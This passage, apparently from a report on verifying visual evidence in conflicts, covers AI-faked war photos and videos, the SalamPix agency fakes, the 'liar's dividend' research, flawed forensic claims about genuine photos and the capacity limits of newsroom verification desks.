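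Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics specialist, was more cautious than many of the headlines. He told ABC News in Australia that the video's quality was "too poor for proper analysis", but that his team doubted it was authentic (Taouk and Hair, 2025). He thought it more likely that someone had made it from the 2023 photo with an image-to-video generator. When he discussed the consequences, he still said "if this video is, in fact, fake".

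The clip had other warning signs. Straight lines in the door wobbled when it exploded, and the label on the picture read "CAMERA 07" in English. WITNESS's network of specialists also found that AI was probably involved. The *Times* removed the clip and told readers it appeared to be digitally manipulated. The BBC and ARD also deleted it.

The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats, later studied the accounts that had spread the video. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinated network of more than 50 fake X profiles that encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. The network dates from 2023 but posted little until January 2025. Its posts on the day of the strike fit closely with the bombing.

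| Tehran time, 23 June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes on the prison begin |
| 11:52 | An account in the network reports an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another account posts the clip of the gate |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

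Fittarelli and colleagues see the timing as a sign that the operators had planned the video in advance. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The operators had 48 minutes after the first strike, and an image-to-video generator can animate a photo in much less time. The same account posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the end of the bombing. That video is better evidence of preparation because it would have taken longer to make.

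After considering other explanations, the researchers concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the network. They did not identify the agency. It is also uncertain who first published the clip. Farid's company, GetReal, traced the earliest version it could find to a Telegram channel, but Fittarelli and colleagues treat the X account as the original sharer.

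Even without knowing any of this, a news desk had reason to be careful. If the recording was real, somebody had copied it from a security camera at a high-security prison and posted it while bombs were still falling. That was possible, but the desk could have asked who had access to the camera.

The fabrication mattered even though the strike was real, because it showed a single, neat explosion at the gate, which suited Israel's description of a "targeted strike". But Iranian media also reported damage to a prosecutor's office and two courts, and Iranian authorities said 80 people had died. According to Alimardani and Gregory, the dead included people visiting prisoners and people who lived nearby.

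### SalamPix and the agencies that trusted it

In early 2026, German picture editors could find photos from Iran in the databases of dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. An Iranian agency, SalamPix, had supplied some of these photos to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them on to the German ones. Some of the SalamPix photos were fake, and Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe in *Fact check* how these reached newsrooms, including their own at DW.

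One image circulated in January with a caption about security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on the 8th. Another supposedly showed a Tehran street after a missile strike in February. The Belgian agency Belga became suspicious and passed on a tip, according to Kaptur, a publication about the photo industry. The Dutch agency ANP then examined SalamPix's pictures and their metadata and found several signs of fabrication. In early March, Dutch media reported that ANP had removed about 1,000 photos.

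Two days later, the Dutch broadcaster RTL said it had used three of them. *Der Spiegel* soon admitted it had published one too, and DW found others in its own articles. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or sent clients "kill notices", which are instructions to stop using a picture.

The figure of 1,000 covers everything from the supplier, which ANP blocked because it suspected that some of the photos were altered. *Der Spiegel* had the forensics company Neuramancer examine five suspicious-looking images. The company classified three as probably AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the AI tool Flux 2, and the company found nothing wrong with the fifth, a picture of schoolgirls, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*.

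Some of the mistakes were visible to anyone who zoomed in. In the street scene, the writing on a wall and a car was neither Persian nor Arabic. The gunman in the January picture wore two different shoes, and part of one hand was missing. A Persian-speaking editor might have rejected the street scene in a minute, but the newsrooms assumed somebody had already checked it.

German law gives them a reason to assume this. Under "agency privilege", a publisher that takes material from a recognised news agency is generally not liable if the material turns out to be false. Kaptur explains that the courts developed this principle over about fifty years, and that the Federal Constitutional Court has upheld it. The court reasoned that newsrooms could not report fully and quickly if they had to verify everything themselves. The protection ends when a publisher has a concrete reason for doubt, and publishers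 must act quickly on a kill notice. They must also take more care when a false story could seriously damage someone's reputation.

The privilege determines who is liable, but it is not evidence that a picture is real. Agencies take a similar shortcut because they receive too many pictures to examine each one. They vet a supplier once and then accept most of what it sends, so each company in the chain mainly checks that the previous one is reputable.

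Suppose four companies handle a photo in turn, and each would catch 80% of fakes if it examined every picture. If all four examine the pictures independently, 16 in 10,000 fakes get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016). If only the first company examines them and the other three rely on its judgement, 2,000 in 10,000 get through, although a reader sees the same four names in both cases.

In the SalamPix case, the problem began with the first company to handle the photos. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive acknowledged that SalamPix had been careless. The photos' presence in several databases did not independently confirm them, because the German agencies had all received them from Abaca.

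The agencies and their customers now disagree about who should bear the risk of fakes. Some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to accept full liability for any fake that gets through. BVPA, the German association of picture agencies, replies in *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026) that nobody can guarantee every image, and that picture desks make the final decision to publish. Kaptur also opposes making agencies fully liable, arguing that every company has a reason to check images closely when all of them share responsibility.

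SalamPix's photos got through when companies shared responsibility for checking them, which let each company leave the work to another. Making the agencies liable would give them a stronger reason to check, but might make picture desks even less careful. A more useful agreement would specify which company examines the picture itself, what it looks for and whether it passes on the result. A newsroom would then know whether anybody had contacted the photographer or had only confirmed that SalamPix was an approved supplier.

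Bayer and Scharfenberg (2026), two journalists whose newsrooms had both used the photos, drew a similar lesson for their own investigations. In *Wird OSINT-Journalismus jetzt überflüssig?!*, they told colleagues that geolocation, chronolocation and a plausibility check are no longer nearly enough. They recommended more work on sources and more precise language about what "verified" means.

### What published corrections can measure

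These cases show how verification fails, but not how often. Critics of BBC Verify most often cite a number from Rose's November 2024 article in *UnHerd*. Rose examined "more than 200" stories on BBC Verify's website, from its launch in May 2023 to 5 October 2024, and found 12 that the BBC had later corrected, clarified or withdrawn. He put this at about one in 20. The Spectator's *BBC Verify’s greatest hits* (2026) gave the count as 12 of "the 200 stories it published", which would be 6%.

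The BBC rejected the calculation, saying that Rose had treated openly updated articles as corrected mistakes. The objection has merit, because the 12 items vary widely. The BBC withdrew one article because the data did not support its claim that car insurers charged an "ethnicity penalty". It added information about a witness's employer to a report on deaths around an aid convoy in Gaza. The first problem was faulty statistical reasoning and the second was missing information about a source, and neither concerned whether a video was genuine.

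One case did involve footage. After riots in Britain in August 2024, BBC Verify reported that white men in Humberside had attacked a car carrying men "of Asian heritage". Police later told the BBC that the victims were Eastern European. The attack and the recording were real, but the journalists had misidentified the people in the car. This was a serious error in a story about racist violence, but it counts once in Rose's total, the same as the note about the witness's employer.

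The BBC's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2023) can't substitute for an audit because it leaves out routine corrections to news stories. It does include a December 2023 clarification related to the Al-Ahli coverage, in which the BBC said that a Red Cross post mentioned in a radio interview had not blamed either side for the explosion. Outsiders also have less material to examine than before. The Spectator reports that the BBC told staff in May 2026 that it would not restart the BBC Verify live page, which it had paused some weeks earlier.

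Other organisations publish their mistakes too. Full Fact's *Corrections Log* includes a fact-check that gave a child the wrong name and another that confused miles with square miles. A more substantial entry concerns an estimate of climate policy costs, which had left some costs out. Full Fact published more than 643 fact-checks in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. Dividing the number of corrections by the number of fact-checks would give its correction rate but not its error rate, because some errors may go uncorrected.

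A desk's correction rate can be much lower than its error rate. Suppose two desks each publish 1,000 verified clips. One makes 20 mistakes, looks hard for them and corrects 15. The other makes 60 and corrects only 6. Their correction rates are 1.5% and 0.6%, so the desk that made three times as many mistakes looks more accurate.

Corrections can also take years. One SalamPix image supposedly showed a protest in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. DW examined it in 2026 and found that several people in it had deformed fingers and one had a distorted face. If the agency distributed the image at the time of the protest, more than three years passed before anyone publicly challenged it. Until then, anyone using corrections to count fakes would have treated it as genuine.

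For a survey of the German picture industry, Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor in Hanover who used to run a photo agency, questioned 534 people. Kaptur reports that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Like the counts of fact-checks, this figure is best read as a minimum, and the increase may partly reflect better detection. The survey also counts an outlet that published one AI image in a year the same as one that published hundreds.

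None of these figures includes genuine footage that a desk wrongly rejected. If a journalist decides that a real video of a killing is probably AI-generated and leaves it out, there is no article to correct. A desk could lower its correction rate by publishing only the clips that are easiest to verify, but it would miss important evidence.

Measuring the true error rate would require a random sample of everything a desk had checked, including the clips it rejected. Independent reviewers would re-examine the sample about a year later, when satellite images, court records or other recordings might be available. They would record wrong dates, wrong places, false captions and fabricated recordings separately. No verification desk appears to have published such an audit. Even a good one would leave some clips unresolved and miss any fabrication that also fooled the reviewers.

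## When real footage is dismissed as fabricated

When a verification desk wrongly rejects genuine footage, it issues no correction, and people caught on camera have good reason to encourage this mistake. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos" from 2012. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron later called the benefit of this tactic the liar's dividend. Once people know convincing fakes exist, someone can escape blame by calling authentic evidence fake.

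Cheap fabrication makes it more plausible to claim that real footage is fake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 damaging clips of politicians are fabricated. Every politician in a fabricated clip calls it fake, and so do a quarter of those in genuine clips. That makes about 258 denials, of which 10, or about 4%, are true. Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 clips are fabricated, and three-quarters of the politicians in genuine clips deny them because the excuse no longer sounds absurd. That makes 800 denials, of which 200, or a quarter, are true. Listeners can no longer simply dismiss a denial, although most of the politicians making one are lying. The 200 who are telling the truth will also struggle to be believed.

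In court, a defendant can benefit from claiming that real footage is fake, even if the claim fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* gives the example of a commander who claims that someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The judges may not believe him, but the prosecution may still have to spend time and money on experts.

### Do such denials work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test, five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of an offensive remark that a former politician had really made. In most of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political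 opponents.

The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Politician's statement | After a text report, four experiments | After a video, February 2021 | After a video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
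| Nobody can know what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the remark but saw no response from the politician said they would not support him or her, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, by 0.10, but its lead over a plain denial could be due to chance. Some of the dividend may therefore come from denial in general rather than from claiming misinformation.

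The weak results for video are less reassuring now because they predate cheap video generators. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. The one denial that worked against video came in the later experiment, but Schiff and colleagues note that this experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to side with their party.

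A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. The 182 participants, mostly students in a German sample, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They were asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Those who then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read an apology.

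That gap probably overstates the value of lying. An apology admits the misconduct, which would lower most people's opinion of the politician, and no group saw the politician stay silent. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point difference came from people believing more strongly that the video was manipulated. More worryingly, people who had read the apology, which admitted the video was real, still rated one of the clips at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided about whether it was manipulated.

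Accusations from third parties can also discredit real footage. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine, little-known video of the EU commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting climate policy. Some also read an invented fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or said it contained errors. Both versions made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Neither accusation changed their views on the policy.

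Many people don't look for technical evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fabricated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI, and people mostly judged the recording by its source and their own politics. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that visual distortions can make a video less credible, so genuine phone footage may lose credibility after several platforms have compressed it.

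### The invented heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On 1 March 2026, a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, a state-linked Iranian outlet. Parspix and Abaca distributed the pictures, and newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* published them.

Soon afterwards, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmap overlays" of the photos, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. The user called the photos "very likely all AI-generated images", and others shared the heatmaps as proof.

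A heatmap colours each part of a picture according to some measurement. In image forensics, the brightest colours usually mark irregularities that software has found, such as a pasted patch. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed the heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani, said the coloured areas didn't correspond to any meaningful flaws, and that detectors for AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their colour key was labelled "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

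Kouchari replied on Instagram by posting "original" and "edited" versions side by side. Both showed a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in identical positions. The original had flat, natural light, and the edited version was heavily processed. He wrote that even the raw photos would not convince his accusers. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

There was already better evidence from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. His pictures showed different victims. They aren't fully independent of Kouchari's, because Parspix and Abaca distributed both photographers' work. But together with Kouchari's originals, they make a strong case that the scene was real, while the case against it rested on coloured pictures that weren't based on any known measurement.

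### A crowd photo and a screenshot

On 9 March, the *New York Times* published a photo of crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei was announced as Iran's new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a thread saying the photo was "manufactured" and "fabricated". Its evidence included an error-level analysis, which is a real forensic method. FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the method to a 2007 talk by Neal Krawetz at a computer security conference. The first post in the thread drew more than 600,000 views.

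Error-level analysis depends on how JPEG files save space. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with a set of numbers and rounds those numbers. Heavier compression uses coarser rounding. An investigator saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each area changes. Areas that have already been rounded similarly change little, so a patch with a different compression history may stand out.

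For example, suppose a camera rounds to the nearest 10, so a value of 36 in a street scene becomes 40. Someone pastes in a man from an uncompressed picture, where a value of 36 has not been rounded, and saves the result at high quality, rounding to the nearest 2. This leaves both values unchanged, since 40 and 36 are even. The investigator then saves the picture again, rounding to the nearest 10. The street stays at 40, but the man goes from 36 to 40, so he appears as a bright shape on the map.

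A screenshot destroys this history. The phone resizes the picture to fit the screen, which blends neighbouring pixels and shifts the old blocks, and then saves the result as a new image. The differences that remain mostly reflect what the picture shows. Sharp edges and fine texture change more than clear sky, so a crowd, which is full of edges, would appear bright whether the photo was real or not.

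Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found that the account had run at least some of its analysis on screenshots of an Instagram post, with parts of Instagram's interface still around the photo. Even with the original file, the method would have been poorly suited to testing whether AI had made the whole picture, because a fully generated image can have the same compression history throughout, just like an untouched photo.

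The account also published a "normal map", the kind of display Silverman calls "forensic cosplay". Normal maps come from 3D graphics, where they help software work out how light falls on a surface. Making one from a flat photo turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns, which reveal nothing about how the picture was made.

The *Times* replied that the analysis used a reposted copy and "misrepresents standard image compression behavior". The account then deleted the posts that called the photo manufactured or fabricated, and suggested it had only been reminding the media to verify images. By then, anlen and Alimardani write, the claim had taken hold among Iranians abroad, though they cite no survey showing how widely.

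### Why authenticity is harder to show

The *Times* could discredit the analysis by pointing out one mistake, but that did not authenticate the photo. Wojciak and anlen report that showing a file is authentic is "far harder" than exposing a fake, because it takes deeper technical analysis, several kinds of evidence and knowledge of the local context.

Suppose that genuine footage always passes a certain kind of check and that a good fabrication fails it 30% of the time. A clip that fails must then be fabricated, but one that passes has only a 59% chance of being real if it was equally likely to be real or fake beforehand. If it passes five independent checks of this kind, the chance rises to 86%. In practice, failing a check is weaker evidence than this, because genuine footage can look wrong. The strange desk and shadow in the Iranian television clip made sense once investigators found a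 clearer copy, and detectors also raise false alarms.

Ruling out AI is also not enough to authenticate a recording, because a human impersonator would leave no traces of AI. When a recording appeared in which a Georgian cleric seemed to withdraw his support for protesters, fact-checkers asked WITNESS's experts both whether it was AI-generated and whether the cleric was really the person speaking.

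Experts can't always determine whether a recording is real. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports three audio cases described by Sam Gregory of WITNESS. In the first, a politician dismissed recordings as AI-made, but they turned out to be real. The second, a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible, was also real. In the third, a military leader seemed to call over a walkie-talkie for the bombing of civilians, and the experts couldn't prove whether the recording was real or fake. If a recording like that is real, the uncertainty is enough to let the speaker keep denying it.

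Wojciak and anlen also write that false accusations of AI use are growing faster than AI manipulation. They see many disputed files, so their impression deserves attention, but they give no counts, and their cases aren't a typical sample.

### Which replies persuade

An original file mainly helps specialists, because most readers don't know how to examine one. Kouchari's side-by-side pictures on Instagram couldn't replace that examination, since a determined forger could make a flat-looking "original" from an edited picture.

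Footage from a second angle is easier to understand because readers can see for themselves that the same wall and debris appear in both pictures, without trusting anybody's software.

Explaining the method also helps, especially if the explanation names one specific mistake that anyone can check. "They analysed a screenshot with Instagram's buttons in it" is a better public reply than a long explanation of compression. There is some experimental support for replying. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check that rejected a politician's false claim reduced the politician's gain from 0.08 to almost nothing. But the gain was small to begin with, so this is weak evidence that a fact-check could undo a larger one.

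More detailed disclosures don't always increase trust. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) tested detailed disclosures of AI use in images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The 15 viewers found the disclosures useful, but that did not consistently make them trust what the images showed. LeeYouk also cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI in news made readers check sources more and trust the news less. A news desk might reasonably accept that trade-off, since readers who check sources can find Vakili's pictures.

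### When doubt is reasonable

Some people had sensible reasons to doubt Kouchari's photos. The published versions were heavily processed, and such processing may include AI-based enhancement, which can confuse automated checks. He worked for an outlet with links to a state that circulated forgeries during the war. Abaca, which distributed his pictures, had also distributed the SalamPix fakes that fooled DW and other newsrooms. These reasons justified asking for the unedited files, but an invented heatmap was still poor evidence of fabrication.

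Heavy processing of a picture can seriously harm the people in it. In April 2026, President Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women, with a screenshot of a post claiming they faced hanging, and asked Iran's leaders to release them. Alimardani (2026) explains in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* that the photos were real but had smoothed faces and stylised black backgrounds, probably from AI retouching. Human rights groups had documented the women's cases, although only one had a confirmed death sentence. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news". The Iranian embassy in South Africa then mocked it with a grid of eight AI-generated women and thanked ChatGPT.

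Here the false claims about executions gave the judiciary a valid objection, and the retouching made real prisoners look invented. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, had already made a similar mistake when it shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners supposedly being taken to a military base to serve as human shields. The judiciary correctly identified the video as fabricated, then used it to dismiss other evidence about Iran's prisons.

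Alimardani distinguishes AI enhancement, which starts from a photo of a real person, from generation, which can invent a person. A simple label can hide this difference. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study with 1,354 survey participants, found that AI labels can make people hesitate over true claims (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). If a platform labels a retouched photo of a real prisoner the same way as a generated image, viewers may well doubt that she exists.

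Photographers can avoid much of this by editing news pictures lightly and keeping the untouched files. Sceptics should be able to name the evidence that would change their minds. Those who asked for Kouchari's originals and a second angle in early March were doing what a good verification desk does, but anyone who still cited the heatmaps after seeing both was no longer trying to verify anything.

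## How much a desk can check, and what flooding does to it

Settling the argument over Kouchari's photos took two outside specialists, his unedited files and a second photographer's pictures. No desk can put that much work into everything it receives. In early 2026, agencies were sending DW an average of 140,000 pictures a day. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take 389 hours, or a day's work for about 65 people if each spent six hours looking at pictures. Ten seconds might be enough to notice a gunman's mismatched shoes, but not to search for an earlier copy.

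Flooding is the arrival of more material than a desk can check, whether or not anyone intends it. It began long before AI video. Deutch and McAvoy (2021) estimated in *40 years' Worth of Footage from Syria Alone* that Syrian Archive had preserved 40 years' worth of video that people had posted as evidence of serious crimes. A person who watched for six hours a day, 230 days a year, would need about 254 years to watch it all. Mnemonic, which grew out of Syrian Archive, has since reported that its archives for several conflicts hold more than 30 million records, equivalent to over 100 years of video.

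### How many incidents investigators get through

The best figures on how much a team can verify come from the war in Ukraine. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, Bellingcat's public map showed 1,094 incidents, according to the Reuters Institute. Nick Waters worked on the map with three full-time and six part-time colleagues, and volunteers did much of the geolocation. Three years later, Bellingcat (2026) put the number of verified cases at over 2,500. The team had therefore added about 470 a year since February 2023, less than half as many as in the first year. The slowdown could reflect less new footage, less staff time or both.

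Other teams have higher totals. CIR's *The war in maps* (2025) reports 4,370 verified incidents over almost three years. Volunteers at the Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a group founded by Russian open-source researchers, record every attack that kills or injures a civilian in Ukraine or Russia. CIT's *Blood on the Negotiating Table* (2026) reports more than 14,000 entries since autumn 2023.

| Team and period | What it counts | Total | Average per day |
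|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingcat, February 2022 to February 2023 | Incidents with potential civilian harm | 1,094 | 3 |
| CIR, February 2022 to January 2025 | Incidents with damage or civilian harm | 4,370 | 4 |
| CIT, autumn 2023 to February 2026 | Attacks with at least one casualty | Over 14,000 | About 16 |

CIT has a higher rate but checks each incident less thoroughly. According to The Insider, its volunteers rely mainly on statements by officials, including those in occupied areas, and geolocate the attack when they can. Bellingcat maps an incident only if it can confirm the exact location and that the footage is original. Even Bellingcat's check is well short of what a court might need. Its *Civilian Harm in Ukraine* explains that forensic analysis of the same incidents is a separate job that will take many months. Bellingcat and GLAN published in-depth investigations of Kharkiv in 2025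 that covered only 32 incidents.

Desks don't seem to publish measurements of how long a check takes, and nobody can work it out from these totals. One incident may involve a single clip or twenty, and the totals leave out the time investigators spent on clips they couldn't place.

### What happens as a queue fills up

Suppose a desk has 12 people who each spend six hours a day checking clips, and a clip takes one person an average of 1.5 hours. The desk can then check (12 × 6) / 1.5 = 48 clips a day.

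If exactly one clip arrived every seven and a half minutes and each took exactly 1.5 hours, nothing would ever have to wait. In reality, clips arrive in bursts, and one may take ten minutes and the next a whole afternoon. Some clips therefore arrive when everybody is busy. In a standard queueing model, their average wait, in working days, is

average wait = 1 / (48 − clips arriving per day)

| Clips arriving per day | Share that have to wait | Average wait for those clips |
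|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 45 minutes |
| 46 | 84% | 3 hours |
| 47 | 92% | 6 hours, a full working day |
| 48 or more | Eventually almost all | Keeps growing |

In the model, arrivals and checking times vary randomly and staff take clips in order, so a real desk's waits would differ. But delays will rise sharply at any desk that gets close to its limit. Going from 46 clips a day to 47 doubles the wait. At 40 clips a day, the desk has a sixth of its time to spare, which a manager looking for savings might consider waste. But if one person leaves, capacity falls to 44 clips a day. The average wait at 40 clips a day then doubles to 90 minutes, and at 46 the backlog keeps growing.

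Suppose a war breaks out and 400 clips arrive every day. The desk can check 12% of them, and the other 352 join a backlog that it will never clear. Checking all of them would take 100 people, 88 more than the desk has. At about a dollar for a fifteen-second fabrication, a forger could produce 352 clips a day for roughly $350. Staff can reject crude fakes in seconds, so these figures exaggerate the forger's advantage, though much less if the fakes are good.

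### The flood in the 2026 Iran war

During the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, AFP's fact-checkers published more than 500 debunks in just over a month, or about 16 a day across a global network. Chopra (2026) reports for AFP in *What's real anymore?* that the agency had never seen such a rate in a comparable crisis, and that the volume of fakes had largely outpaced what professional fact-checkers could handle. Between a fifth and a quarter of the debunks involved AI, and the rest dealt with other kinds of falsehood.

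AFP was describing its own workload, and nobody measured how many clips went unchecked, but other fact-checkers had the same impression. On the fifth day of the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that it might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any earlier conflict, according to *AI on the frontlines* by Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of public broadcasters.

The *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That is about eight a day, which the imaginary desk of 12 could check in a morning. The count is a minimum, but it is low enough to suggest that much of the workload came from elsewhere, including recycled footage and many copies of the same fakes. BBC Verify found one AI video of missiles hitting Tel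 Aviv in more than 300 posts, according to *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB's version of the BBC report.

Doubts about real footage also created work. One false rumour left fact-checkers with three genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to defend. In the first, light on his palm looked like a sixth finger, and a rumour spread that he was dead and an AI double had replaced him. He then posted a video from a coffee shop, holding up both hands. Sceptics asked why his cup was still full after a large sip, and one detector gave the video a 96.9% score for AI, though other detectors' results contradicted this. After a third video, with the American ambassador, people compared Netanyahu's ears with older pictures.

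Many of the people who posted fakes were after money. X's head of product said that about 99% of accounts sharing AI war footage were trying to exploit its payments to creators. X can see which accounts earn money but not what their owners want, so the figure is uncertain. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. To qualify for payment, an account needs a paid subscription and five million views in three months.

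An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing got more than 12 million views. At those rates, it would have earned about $100 to $150 even if every view had come from a verified user. A network of X accounts that drew more than a billion views with AI content about the war would have made at most about $12,000. A clip that costs one dollar to make pays for itself after roughly 100,000 paid views, but a single hit earns very little, so the payments reward people who post many clips. Software can now automate much of the making and posting. X said it would suspend creators from the payment scheme for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI war videos, but Chopra reports that such content kept spreading.

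Governments used AI-generated media for political ends. Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the strike on the school in Minab. Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video of him urging Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak, to overthrow their rulers. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, the footage was real but the audio was AI-generated. Iran's popular Lego-style animations, described in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, told political stories without pretending to be footage, so verifiers had much less to check.

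### Choosing what to check

When a desk can examine only 12% of what arrives, how it chooses what to check matters more than how carefully it checks. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at the *Washington Post*, told Columbia Journalism Review that open-source investigators shouldn't try to debunk every viral AI video. She worries that such work could sideline their own investigations.

The alternative is triage, which means sorting clips by how urgently they need attention. A desk might consider how many people have seen a clip, how much harm it could do if false, what it would prove if real, and whether a check is likely to succeed. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 clips matter. If staff pick 48 at random, they will check two or three of those 20. If they first spend a minute on each of the 400, they will have time for about four fewer full checks, but the 43 or so clips they can still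 examine might include 15 of the 20. They would then check about six times as many important clips, though they would still miss five.

Ranking clips by views brings a clip to a desk's attention only after it has spread, and people can buy views to push a decoy to the top of the list. The ranking also works against the rarest evidence, since the only video of a soldier shooting a prisoner on a rural road may have 40 views. A desk could set aside a few checks a day for clips picked at random from the rejected pile. This would take little time and would show what kind of material the quick look tends to miss.

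Starting early saves work. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* described a "golden window" of about 30 minutes after news breaks, before old and unrelated videos swamp the genuine ones. The window was shrinking, and in the example above, even a desk with time to spare would leave some clips waiting more than 30 minutes.

Investigators can sometimes predict which facts people will soon dispute. After federal agents shot Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, Bellingcat published its findings on social media as it made them, instead of spending a day on an article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told Columbia Journalism Review that the team expected false statements from the government and wanted to get ahead of them. He thinks the posts also helped journalists question the White House. Publishing piecemeal leaves less time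 to catch mistakes, but here the team could compare several recordings of the same shooting.

Any system that picks out individual incidents can also miss a pattern. Deutch and McAvoy, who both worked at Mnemonic, argue that one-off investigations leave most of the footage unused and fail to show what years of attacks do to a population. Their team built a database of attacks on medical facilities in Syria, defined visible signs that an attack was deliberate, and checked every incident for them. More than 90% of the attacks had at least one sign, a finding that no single video could have supported. The database took years to assemble, so this approach suits an archive better than a newsroom in the first week of a war.

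### Sharing the work

When the same fake appears in 300 posts, a desk needs to check it fully only once. At 1.5 hours each, 300 separate checks would take 450 hours, while one full check and a one-minute comparison for each post would take about six and a half hours. Databases of exposed fakes, such as the one in the Verification Plugin, make this possible. They also help when an old fake returns. AFP's fact-checkers found that claims they had debunked kept resurfacing.

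Matching has worked because copying a video used to be much easier than making a new one. Now a forger can generate 300 different videos of the same explosion for about $300, and a search for copies won't connect them. Matching can also spread a desk's mistakes. If the desk wrongly labels a real video as AI-generated, every matched copy will get the same wrong label.

Newsrooms can also divide a check between them. After the Minab strike, broadcasters in the Eurovision network worked together to find the school. This can save each newsroom hours, as long as everyone knows who checked what. The newsrooms that published SalamPix's fakes had each relied on other companies to check them, but none had.

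Volunteers can take on part of a check if someone reviews their work. Bellingcat's staff collected the footage for its map of Ukraine, and members of its Global Authentication Project worked out where each incident had happened. The group includes Ukrainian speakers and people who know the places shown. Staff then compared the coordinates with their own evidence. Bellingcat says the locations are accurate to within 150 metres.

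If volunteers did the first hour of each 1.5-hour check, the imaginary desk's staff would need only half an hour per clip and could finish 144 a day instead of 48, which is still far below 400. Volunteers would also have to supply 144 hours of reliable work every day. Staff could go faster by spending less time on each review, but they would then be more likely to miss a careless volunteer, or one who had joined to plant false locations.

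Platforms have tried using much larger crowds. On X, any approved user can propose a Community Note that adds context to a post, and others rate it. The note becomes public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political camp to control the notes, but collecting the ratings takes time.

The video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing had no note after 20 hours and 10 million views, the analyst Tal Hagin pointed out. When a note appeared a few hours later, the video had more than 12 million views. Most viewers had seen it without a correction, and those who never return to the post won't see the note. This is one case and may not be typical, but Chopra says researchers have repeatedly questioned how well the system works.

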